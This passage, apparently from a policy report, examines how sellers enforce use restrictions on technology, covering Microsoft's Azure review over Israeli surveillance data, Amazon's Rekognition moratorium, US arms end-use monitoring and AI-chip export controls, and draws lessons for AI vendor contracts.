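In early 2025, press reports that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology in the war in Gaza led employees to demand answers. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) said on 15 May that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that the military had used its cloud service, Azure, or its AI products to target or harm people, or that the defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

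The statement also said that Microsoft can't see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, and that it had no view of the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Because the review couldn't cover either, its finding of "no evidence" was weak and didn't justify the company's stated belief that it had honoured its human rights commitments.

On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence service, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from its mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's unofficial slogan was reportedly "a million calls an hour", according to CTech. On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consultancy. Microsoft said that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use.

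Microsoft told staff the outcome on 25 September. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), the company's vice chair and president, wrote that it had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled certain subscriptions to specific cloud storage and AI services.

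Reviewers never opened the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers not to. They relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources outside the company with information Microsoft couldn't obtain itself.

Microsoft may already have had some of this evidence in May, since ordinary billing records show how much storage a customer buys and in which country. The first review covered the broad question of whether the technology had harmed anyone, whereas reviewers in the second had a named type of data, a military unit and a specific allegation to check. A provider could make better use of billing records by deciding in advance which changes will trigger a review, such as a sudden rise in an intelligence customer's audio storage. Such a rise wouldn't prove surveillance, but reviewers could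 start from it without reading any files.

Microsoft acted while its review was still under way, on evidence that supported "elements" of the reporting. Smith did not say that the company had proved a breach. If the contract had allowed suspension only after a proven violation, acting would have been much harder, because the proof was in files Microsoft had promised not to open.

The surveillance may have continued with little disruption. According to extracts from the Guardian's later reporting, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Lawfare notes that Israeli news outlets quoted military officials as saying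 the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data first.

Those officials had reason to play down the damage, and the report of a move to Amazon relies on anonymous sources. Still, seven weeks passed between the article and Microsoft's announcement, ample time to copy the files. The suspension ended Microsoft's storage of the calls, but nobody outside the unit has shown that it reduced the number of calls recorded or searched.

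### Project Nimbus and the right to suspend

Google and Amazon may have given up the power that Microsoft used. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing leaked finance ministry documents, that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if its use breaks their terms of service.

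The outlets' evidence for the ban on suspension comes from the documents. Their claim that Microsoft's bid for Nimbus suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands comes from interviews with sources familiar with the negotiations. If those sources are right, Microsoft lost a large contract partly because it wanted to keep certain powers that its competitors gave up to win it.

Google has said repeatedly that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. It also says the contract isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Amazon's reply to the October report mainly addressed a separate allegation that the companies had agreed to secretly warn Israel when foreign courts demanded its data. Amazon denied having any process for getting around its legal duties, and Google also rejected the allegation.

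Google's position and the reported clause could both be accurate, because a policy can bind a customer while another part of the contract removes the penalty for ignoring it. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether an exception would let the companies act after a serious breach. A drafter should check the suspension and termination clauses before relying on any promise that an acceptable use policy "applies".

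Employees at Microsoft and Google protested against their companies' work for Israel. The New Arab reports that Microsoft's protests ended with a dozen employees fired or arrested. But Smith acknowledged in his announcement how much staff cared about the matter, and the company eventually cut off some services. Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over Nimbus in April 2024 and kept the contract. The Nimbus contract's reported ban on suspending service would explain part of the difference, since Google's managers would have had no lawful way to stop even if they agreed with the protesters. The ban would also have given managers who didn't want to stop a reason to refuse.

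If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon and the Nimbus terms covered them, Microsoft's decision led to the data moving to a host with less power to object.

### Amazon's moratorium on police face recognition

A provider that can't detect misuse by individual customers can withdraw the product from all of them. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its face recognition service, for a year. In 2021 it extended the suspension until further notice.

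Amazon didn't accuse any police force of breaking its terms. The case against its product, Rekognition, rested more on outside tests. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later found that an Amazon face analysis tool made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed the methods of both tests.

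Amazon would have struggled to enforce restrictions on individual customers anyway. Andy Jassy, then head of its cloud business, told the US broadcaster PBS in a 2020 interview that he didn't think Amazon knew how many police departments were using the technology. Under a blanket moratorium, the company doesn't have to judge each search, but it still has to recognise which customers are police.

Very little is known about the effect of Amazon's moratorium. Amazon never published a list of the police forces it cut off, and specialist vendors such as Clearview AI kept selling face recognition to police. Some forces may have given up the technology, while others bought it elsewhere. Without figures for searches or arrests before and after the moratorium, nobody can say how many wrongful identifications it prevented.

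The moratorium was also narrower than the announcement suggested. In January 2024 the trade publication FedScoop reported that the US Justice Department had disclosed an FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon said the moratorium covered police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations. Rekognition can also search images for objects, so an agency could use other parts of the service without breaking the rule.

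Giving up these customers cost Amazon very little. Records obtained by the ACLU showed that an Oregon sheriff's office, one of the best-known users, paid only a few dollars a month. Microsoft's loss was also limited, because it disabled only some subscriptions and kept the defence ministry as a customer. An AI developer that bans a propagandist's account gives up even less. Ending a large government contract would cost a provider more, and under the reported Nimbus terms, providers would have given up the option to cut off the customer before any dispute began.

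Microsoft's case suggests that a provider should negotiate three terms while the customer still wants the deal. The first is a right to suspend a single service on reasonable suspicion, using billing and usage records as evidence. The second is a duty on the customer to keep logs throughout the contract. The third is an independent inspector, trusted by both sides, who can examine content the provider has promised not to read. Unit 8200 apparently moved its recordings within days of the Guardian's article, so a duty to keep logs that began only with Microsoft's review might have come too late. A duty in force from the start would not have stopped the transfer, but it could have left a record of what the unit had stored and searched.

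## Checking use after delivery: arms end-use monitoring

Microsoft had to investigate its Israeli customer without opening the customer's files. The US government negotiates more access when it supplies weapons, and foreign governments agree before delivery to let American officials inspect what they receive. In 1996 Congress also required the executive branch to run an end-use monitoring programme, which checks after delivery where a weapon is, who holds it and, less often, what the holder does with it. People drafting AI restrictions can therefore study what three decades of inspections have revealed about customers' conduct.

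### What the buyer agrees to

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets out the conditions of a government-to-government transfer in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). The recipient may use the weapons only for authorised purposes, needs consent before passing them on, and must keep them secure. The sale contract, called a letter of offer and acceptance, usually contains these terms. If the contract names no purposes, a short list in the Arms Export Control Act applies, which includes internal security and legitimate self-defence. A government could describe much of what its police do to protesters as internal security, so this list leaves room for the same kind of argument as "all lawful purposes" in OpenAI's contract.

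In one case GAO examined, a partner appeared to be using an American-supplied aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department found no violation because the sale contract was too vague about how the partner could use the aircraft. It then told the embassy to clarify the limits.

The main penalty is the loss of future supplies. If the President or Congress finds that a recipient has substantially violated its agreement, further transfers stop until the President is satisfied that the violation has ended and will not recur. The President can allow some sales to continue by certifying that a cut-off would seriously harm US security, unless Congress passes a resolution against the recipient. The State Department must promptly tell Congress when a substantial violation may have occurred.

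The type of sale determines which department checks. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers under a licence from the department. This licensing system is separate from the one for commercial goods such as chips. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers most weapons that the government itself sells or gives away.

### One missile under Golden Sentry

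The Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, costs about $79,000, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). It requires enhanced monitoring, which the Pentagon reserves for sensitive items that would do particular damage if the wrong people got them.

Before a Javelin leaves for Ukraine, the military department supplying it must send its serial number to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which enters the number in a database. Someone then has to inventory the missile within 90 days, and again within a year of each inventory. If an inventory is overdue, the database marks the missile as delinquent.

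In peacetime, American officials at the embassy count the stock and inspect the storage site every year. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and would examine a missile for tampering if he found a broken seal. Since December 2022, the rules have allowed a country at war to count its own stock and report the results. Ukrainian forces now send quarterly inventories, some made with barcode scanners.

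Ukraine would need written consent from the State Department to give the missile to another country. If a soldier fires it, the Ukrainian military reports the serial number as expended, and American officials move the record to an inactive list. The entry would read "expended in combat", and officials don't have to record whether the missile hit a tank or a house.

### Reading the Blue Lantern figures

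Blue Lantern officials can check a buyer before State issues a licence, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises State's latest annual figures in *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. In the 2025 fiscal year, officials started checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, up from 292 the year before. Their watch list of about 295,000 names matched parties on applications 173,514 times. Even if many applications produced several matches, officials checked only a small fraction of the applications with matches.

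They closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 per cent of them unfavourable. The leading reasons were:

| Reason | Cases in 2024 | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Derogatory information, or an unreliable foreign party | 27 | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or the receipt of goods | 10 | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed | 1 | 9 |
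| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The reasons for 2025 add up to 118, but there were about 95 unfavourable cases, so some cases must have had more than one reason. None of the categories is specifically about what anyone did with a weapon. A company that refuses to cooperate may be hiding a diversion (passing the goods to an end user or end use the sale did not permit), or it may resent the visit.

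After an unfavourable check, the State Department may deny an application or return it without action, remove a party from a licence, update its watch list or refer the case to its compliance office. If the check happens before shipment, this can keep a weapon from leaving the country.

Officials choose which cases to check, so the 27 per cent figure is not a rate of misuse. GAO's 2022 report on Central America lists 20 indicators that may trigger a check, such as an unfamiliar end user. Suppose 100 of 10,000 licences involve a dishonest buyer, and officials check the 300 most suspicious licences and find 80 of those buyers. They would report an unfavourable rate of 27 per cent, although only 1 per cent of all licences involved a dishonest buyer. They would also have missed 20 dishonest buyers, and readers could not tell this from the published figure.

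Comparisons between years have the same weakness. The unfavourable share was over 40 per cent in 2019, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*, and more than a third in 2024, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. Officials started about a third more checks in 2025, and a wider selection would normally include cases that are less suspicious, so a lower share that year would not necessarily mean that buyers had become more honest.

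The regional figures are even weaker evidence. The share of checks with unfavourable results in South and Central Asia rose from 17 to 50 per cent, but the region accounted for only 4 per cent of new checks, or about 16 cases.

An AI provider's misuse figures need the same caution if its reviewers look only at conversations a classifier has flagged. The provider could estimate the actual rate of misuse by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic, if its contracts allow it. The sample would have to be large if misuse is rare.

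### Overdue inventories in Ukraine and Israel

The Pentagon's inspector general found in January 2024 that officials had not properly tracked more than $1 billion in sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps ‘delinquent’ tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (2024) reported. Most of the items were night vision devices, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon fell short in tracking $1 billion in Ukraine aid, IG finds* (2024). The auditors found no diversion, but they hadn't set out to look for it.

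The follow-up report in December 2024 showed that inventories were overdue for 12 per cent of the sensitive items in May 2024, down from 60 per cent in June 2023. The value of the overdue items fell from $1 billion to $200 million, even though Ukraine received many more weapons in the meantime.

Part of the improvement came from better information. Ukraine's quarterly reports gave American officials data on thousands of items they had been unable to count. The suppliers had also started sending serial numbers before shipment, and staff at the transit bases in Poland had clearer procedures.

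The rest came from officials taking items off the overdue list when Ukraine reported them as fired, lost or destroyed. About two thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and nobody had ever inventoried nine tenths of those. The inspector general thought Ukrainian forces had probably fired many of them before anyone kept records by serial number, which is plausible for missiles in a war but is still an assumption.

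Self-reporting also produced mistakes. Ukraine had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended, but they later turned up in its stocks. Officials caught the errors by comparing one quarterly report with earlier ones, which a single annual declaration would not have allowed.

Weapons that reached Ukraine through other countries were harder to track. The database had no inventory data for 30 per cent of them, because the State Department could approve a transfer without anyone telling the American officials responsible for Ukraine or the sending country. An AI developer could similarly lose track of its customers if an integrator can add end users without telling the developer.

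The latest official account, the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), covers April to June 2026. In it, the US military command in Europe reported no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of American weapons in Ukraine, though it does not count battlefield capture as diversion. Ukraine may be an unusually cooperative customer because it depends on American weapons and has committed to investigating suspected diversions.

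The Intercept (2025) cites Ukraine to argue that "more of the leaks get plugged" when the government tracks its weapons. That may be true, but the audits measured completed inventories, not leaks. Testing whether the extra checks prevented any diversion would require comparing weapons losses before and after the improvement, or comparing losses from the checked stocks with losses from similar stocks that nobody checked.

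Monitoring in Israel got worse over a similar period. In December 2025 the inspector general published the *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025). *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon had records for only 44 per cent of the sensitive items in Israel by November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza. Officials also failed to track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already deployed much of the equipment.

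The auditors blamed a shortage of staff and wartime conditions. They said they worried that adversaries might obtain American technology. That is a reasonable concern for the Pentagon, but a complete inventory would not show whether Israeli forces had used the munitions lawfully.

### Jeeps in Guatemala and rifles in Honduras

Between 2013 and 2018 the Pentagon gave Guatemala 220 Jeeps for task forces that fought drug trafficking. On 31 August 2018, President Jimmy Morales announced that he would end the mandate of a UN-backed commission that was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. That day, seven of the Jeeps, with weapons mounted on them, circled the US embassy and then parked outside the commission's headquarters. The US government considered this intimidation, according to GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), a review of American equipment in Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador.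 Guatemala said it had sent the Jeeps to protect justice and security bodies.

American officials reviewed at least four more allegations. People reported seeing the Jeeps on a university campus whose students had protested against Morales, twice on patrol in the capital and, in October 2021, at protests against a mine. The Pentagon could not establish when or where the photographs of the mine protests had been taken. Both agencies had initially recorded only the embassy incident in their tracking files, so anyone relying on those files would have missed the other allegations.

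Neither agency opened a formal investigation. The Pentagon had supplied the Jeeps under a counter-narcotics law that did not require Golden Sentry monitoring, so State concluded that it was not responsible. The Pentagon replied that it only reports allegations and that State investigates them. Guatemala had signed documents allowing the Pentagon to monitor the equipment, but no one was required to.

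The Pentagon's own review found repeated misuse, so in February 2019 the Pentagon stopped giving the task forces equipment and training, and it withheld 38 more Jeeps worth almost $3 million. It had no authority to take back the Jeeps already delivered. In 2022 it asked Guatemala to transfer them to the army, and Guatemala agreed but had not done so by that July.

A 2018 newspaper article reported that military police in Honduras had used American-made rifles to injure and kill civilians. Neither agency investigated. State officials said it was unclear whether the rifles came from a company or a Pentagon programme, and therefore which office should investigate. State's own human rights report on El Salvador for 2021 described credible accounts of unlawful killings by security forces. State officials told GAO they had not considered using such reports to look for misuse of American equipment.

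The inspections probably would not have found any of this. Pentagon officials told GAO that Golden Sentry checks whether the recipient still has the equipment and keeps it secure, not how the recipient uses it, although the programme's guidance includes a commitment to prevent misuse. Officials counted one routine check as complete after seeing a social media post of an American-supplied aircraft being loaded with Covid vaccines. They completed another by watching five helicopters fly past at an independence celebration.

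Even the custody checks had gaps. In El Salvador, officials monitored only 35 of 303 sensitive items because they wrongly believed the rest did not need enhanced checks.

The Pentagon defended its approach in a letter to GAO, saying that third parties are more likely to discover misuse because its own staff don't watch recipients' operations. It added that it relies on recipients' assurances and on their "strong self-interest" in keeping American approval for future transfers. That incentive is real, but Guatemala allegedly kept misusing the Jeeps after American officials complained.

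GAO recommended in 2022 that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance that arms are used properly, and the Pentagon agreed. In December 2025 it was still working with the State Department on a study, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

### Allegations without findings

According to GAO's 2025 report, the Pentagon's tracker listed 158 possible violations of transfer agreements by February 2025. Officials had learned of 12 from news or social media and 15 from the recipients themselves.

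State has to decide which incidents are violations, but it had no set procedure or deadline for doing so. Of the 53 open cases, 23 had been with State for more than three years. One closed case concerned an anti-tank missile that an adversary had obtained. The tracker contained the missile's serial number, but the official responsible told GAO he had not investigated. Another official could not remember an allegation that a military vehicle had reached a terrorist organisation.

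The State Department reported three violations to Congress between January 2019 and February 2025. It could not show whether it had considered reporting most of the other incidents. Some were probably trivial, since a storage door with the wrong type of lock can breach an agreement. But without recorded decisions, neither Congress nor the department's staff can tell which incidents were serious.

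This weakens the penalty, because officials who approve new sales may not know about earlier misconduct. GAO selected 12 incidents, each involving a different partner, and found that officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those partners while the investigations were open. Open investigations therefore rarely prevented new sales, though this doesn't show that any particular sale was wrong, since an unproved allegation may not justify refusing one.

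The United States can enforce the rules when it chooses to. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars. But a Pentagon official said embassy staff might not report badly secured night vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host government. An AI company's account managers may be just as reluctant to report a valuable customer.

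Policy since then has emphasised faster sales. In February 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), which called for clear criteria for enhanced monitoring and a group to coordinate the departments' checks. It also ordered a plan to reduce the "onerous" process for approving transfers to third countries. *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities*, an analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, concludes that these instructions mostly imply less regulation. Clearer criteria could still help, because officials in Central America often misclassified equipment.

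### When Switzerland said no

Restrictions on re-exporting weapons can hold even when the buyer badly wants an exception. In 2022 Germany asked Switzerland for permission to send Ukraine about 12,000 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard, an armoured anti-aircraft gun. When it bought the rounds, Germany had agreed not to pass them on without Swiss consent. The Swiss government refused, citing neutrality and its law on war materiel. Germany asked again, was refused again, and did not send the rounds.

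The restriction worked because Germany was willing to ask for permission and accept the answer. It was also easy to apply because Switzerland only had to decide whether Germany could hand over the ammunition, without judging how anyone would use it. An AI contract can similarly require consent before a customer gives another agency access, which is far easier to judge than whether an analyst's query amounts to surveillance.

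The refusal may not have reduced harm. Ukraine wanted the ammunition to shoot down drones and missiles aimed at its cities, so people may have died because it was withheld. Germany also found a substitute when the manufacturer Rheinmetall set up new production there, and the first rounds reached Ukraine in 2023. The Swiss restriction delayed the supply by a year or more but did not end it.

Switzerland also inspects weapons after delivery. It began requiring some buyers to accept on-site checks after Swiss hand grenades, sold to the United Arab Emirates years earlier, turned up in Syria in 2012. Inspectors can discover that grenades are missing from a depot, and the possibility of a visit also gives the buyer a reason not to give them away. Like Golden Sentry, these visits are better at establishing who has a weapon than how the owner uses it.

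### What carries over to AI

The physical differences between a missile and a model change what a seller can check:

| | Missile | Model on the vendor's servers | Model on the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Inspectors count serial numbers | The weights stay with the vendor, which controls accounts | The customer can copy the weights and still have the original |
| Use | Inspectors seldom see it | The vendor can log requests and answers | The vendor sees only what the customer shares |
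| Passing it on | The buyer has to hand over the object | The customer can share a login or pass on outputs | The customer can send a copy |
| Response to a breach | The seller can refuse further sales | The vendor can switch off access | The vendor can withhold updates |

Inventory counts work poorly for AI models. An inventory would come up one short after a Javelin missile was stolen, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so an inspector who checked for it would find nothing wrong. To detect copying from a customer's machines, the vendor would need records of who opened or exported the file.

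A vendor that hosts its model has an advantage over an arms inspector because it can observe part of the use directly. It can log each request centrally and end access within minutes, whereas the Pentagon had to rely on photographs to learn where its Jeeps had gone and couldn't take them back. The vendor loses these abilities if it keeps no logs, can't read logs held on a classified network, or has signed away its right to suspend service.

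Arms-style monitoring would not detect the Pentagon analyst using purchased location records to map the movements of a whole city. Inspectors would check that the account belonged to an approved command, that only authorised staff could log in and that nobody had copied the model, and the analyst's system would pass all three checks.

The administrative lessons carry over more easily. In the case of Guatemala's Jeeps, neither of the two agencies had a duty to investigate, so an AI contract should name who investigates an allegation and by when, including when the developer, cloud host and integrator could each blame another. The vendor should record every allegation and its outcome, and whoever approves a renewal should have to read that record first. The vendor also needs a channel for journalists, employees and affected people to report misuse, since the Pentagon expects to learn of misuse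 mainly from outsiders. Customers' own reports can help if they are frequent enough to compare with one another and with the vendor's data, as in Ukraine.

An AI vendor would find the US government's leverage over arms buyers much harder to copy. The US can threaten to withhold future weapons from a government that depends on them, and even so it often lets violations pass. A vendor selling to the Pentagon is trying to restrain that same US government, which can buy from a competitor.

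## Making sellers answerable: export control compliance

When a foreign government buys American weapons, US officials check how it keeps them. Export controls on commercial goods leave more of the checking to the seller. A company that ships AI chips abroad has to find out who will use them and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can fine a company that ships them unlawfully, and prosecutors can charge its staff. Unlike an exporter, an AI developer that writes a use restriction can decide for itself how hard to look for breaches.

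### What a seller has to know

A seller may need a licence because of what the product is and where it is going, who the buyer is, or what the buyer plans to do with it. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that US companies may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. Other rules apply when the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden end use, such as missile development.

The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts or avoided learning them. A salesperson who suspects that a buyer is a front, and therefore asks no questions, can count as knowing. For many civil violations, BIS doesn't have to prove knowledge, because shipping without a required licence is enough.

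BIS also publishes red flags, such as a customer who declines installation or wants delivery to a freight forwarder. A rule in December 2024 added more, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A seller that notices a red flag has to get an explanation before it ships, but otherwise it can usually rely on what the customer says.

Exporters must keep records for five years, so investigators can reconstruct what a company knew. A company that reports its own violation can expect a lower penalty. Since 2023, BIS has treated a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty.

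For chip factories, BIS has gone beyond the knowledge standard. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires companies that make and package other firms' designs to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips, unless they can show otherwise through an approved route. AI contracts could include a similar presumption, for example that any task covering the location records of more than 1,000 Americans is surveillance unless the customer documents another purpose beforehand.

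### One order for AI chips

Suppose a server maker in California gets an order on 1 December 2026 from a data-centre company in Malaysia. The company is seven months old and wants 128 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

| Question | What the seller finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips going? | Malaysia | The seller needs a licence unless the buyer qualifies as US-headquartered |
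| Who ultimately owns the buyer? | A holding company in a tax haven | The seller has to trace the parent company and its headquarters |
| Who else has influence? | A firm in Shenzhen owns 30 per cent and shares a director with the buyer | The seller should look harder |
| Who will rent the chips? | "Regional AI companies" | The seller should ask for names and parent companies |
| Where will the servers run? | The buyer gives a freight forwarder's warehouse | The seller should ask for a lease and a power contract |

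A rule that took effect on 19 November added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where chip exports need a licence, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to divert chips (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). A buyer's ownership could already trigger the requirement before that rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that chips sold to a buyer with a Chinese ultimate parent need a licence wherever the buyer is located.

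In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace the people who ultimately benefit from the company. The consultancy S-RM (2026) counts large minority stakes and shared board members as red flags that do not automatically trigger a licence requirement. The Shenzhen firm's 30 per cent stake therefore doesn't automatically mean the seller needs a licence, but the seller can't ignore it.

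The November rule also covers customers who rent computing power without receiving the chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule measures this as total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the order comes to roughly 16.2 million. The threshold is 12 million, or about 760 H100s, which Chinese customers would exceed if they rented three quarters of the data centre.

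A careful seller would hold the order and apply for a licence only after the buyer had answered its questions. A less careful one might accept a signed promise not to divert the chips. Given the warehouse address and the vague customer list, that promise would do little to protect the seller if the servers were later found in Shenzhen.

The duty also continues after the sale. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers a later change of use, even if the company then holding the chips took no part in the original deal. A private use restriction can't bind later holders in this way, as Meta found when people passed on copies of Llama. Data centres also have to check their own customers, and Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes them as on the front line of national security law.

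### How often officials check

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in the 2025 calendar year, or roughly 560 for every pre-shipment check. The Malaysian buyer could therefore expect to receive its servers before any American official visited.

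Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks. BIS had only 11 of these officers in 2025, according to the findings of a House bill on congress.wiki. That works out at almost 150 checks each. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) reports that the head of BIS told Congress his budget request would allow 30 officers. BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but GAO found that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

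In June 2026, the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that officers verify less than 1 per cent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce OIG, 2026). A related audit found weaknesses in how BIS picks high-risk shipments, rates the results of its checks and follows up on suspected violations, and the inspector general made six recommendations. Checking a small sample can still deter violations if officials choose it well and act on what they find, but the auditors found problems with both.

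BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Civil penalties rose from about $10 million to $108 million, but $95 million of the 2025 amount came from one case, against the software company Cadence. Without that case, the 2025 civil total would have been about $13 million.

BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in the 2025 fiscal year, but that count is a poor measure of how many chip smugglers BIS caught. Those convicted include a man who conspired to distribute heroin and fentanyl and another who filed false papers for stolen vehicles.

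David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, thinks the fines are too low to deter. The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. The Malaysian order might be worth about $38 million, so the fine could be as high as $76 million. That would worry a large server maker, but a front company could close instead of paying.

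### Seagate and Cadence

In August 2020 BIS extended its restrictions on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Of the three companies that made nearly all the world's hard drives, Western Digital and Toshiba stopped supplying Huawei, while Seagate said publicly that it would continue. Over the next year or so Seagate sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion.

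Seagate knew who the customer was and knew about the rule. BIS alleged that Seagate had misread the rule by considering only the last stage of manufacturing, although American technology at earlier stages also counted. Seagate said it had believed it was complying. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million over five years and to have its compliance audited. BIS also imposed a suspended order that would take away Seagate's export privileges if it broke the settlement.

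A seller that relies on a convenient interpretation of an export control rule risks a fine, because the regulator can reject that interpretation. Under an "any lawful use" clause, by contrast, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide what the clause allows, and the AI vendor can only object.

The fine was a little more than twice the profit BIS estimated Seagate had made. A fine of twice the profit would not deter a company that cared only about money if it put its chance of getting caught below one half. Seagate was easy to catch because it had announced its sales, but a company that hides its sales might reasonably expect a lower chance of getting caught.

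Cadence, which makes chip-design software and hardware, hid a customer's identity. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because it believed the university's supercomputers supported nuclear weapons work. Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under the alias Central South CAD Center. That May the subsidiary's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

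Cadence sold about $45 million of products and technology this way. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, accept three years' probation, and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties, about three times the value of the sales. The penalty may make Cadence and its competitors more careful, but the university had been able to get the tools for years.

The email shows why the knowledge standard is useful. A program that checked customers' names against the Entity List would have missed the alias, and a manager at headquarters might have seen nothing wrong. Investigators could still prove what the staff in China knew because the company had kept their messages.

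BIS has since fined Applied Materials, a maker of chip manufacturing equipment, $252 million for exports to a company on the Entity List. BIS described the fine as the statutory maximum. If BIS calculated that maximum as twice the transaction value, the sales were worth about $126 million.

### How many chips reach China anyway

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers make rough estimates from known cases, trade figures and reports of chips on sale in China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, put the number smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000.

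A more recent estimate is higher. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a figure of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The two estimates are consistent only if smuggling roughly doubled in 2025 or the first median was too low.

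One prosecution suggests that figures of this size are plausible. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, an American company, to China through firms in Southeast Asia. If a server with eight chips costs roughly $300,000, that is about 67,000 chips, or 15 per cent of the higher estimate. One of the accused was a co-founder who sat on Super Micro's board. No court has ruled on the charges yet, but if they are true, one of the company's own directors was working against its compliance staff.

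Another investigation concerns Megaspeed, which agreed to deals for $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Some of those chips may have gone to China, according to reports cited in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled the case (*U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal, 2026).

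These figures show that many chips get past the controls. But Chinese companies would probably have bought far more if they could have ordered them openly, so the figures don't prove that the controls fail.

### Licences, rented chips and location checks

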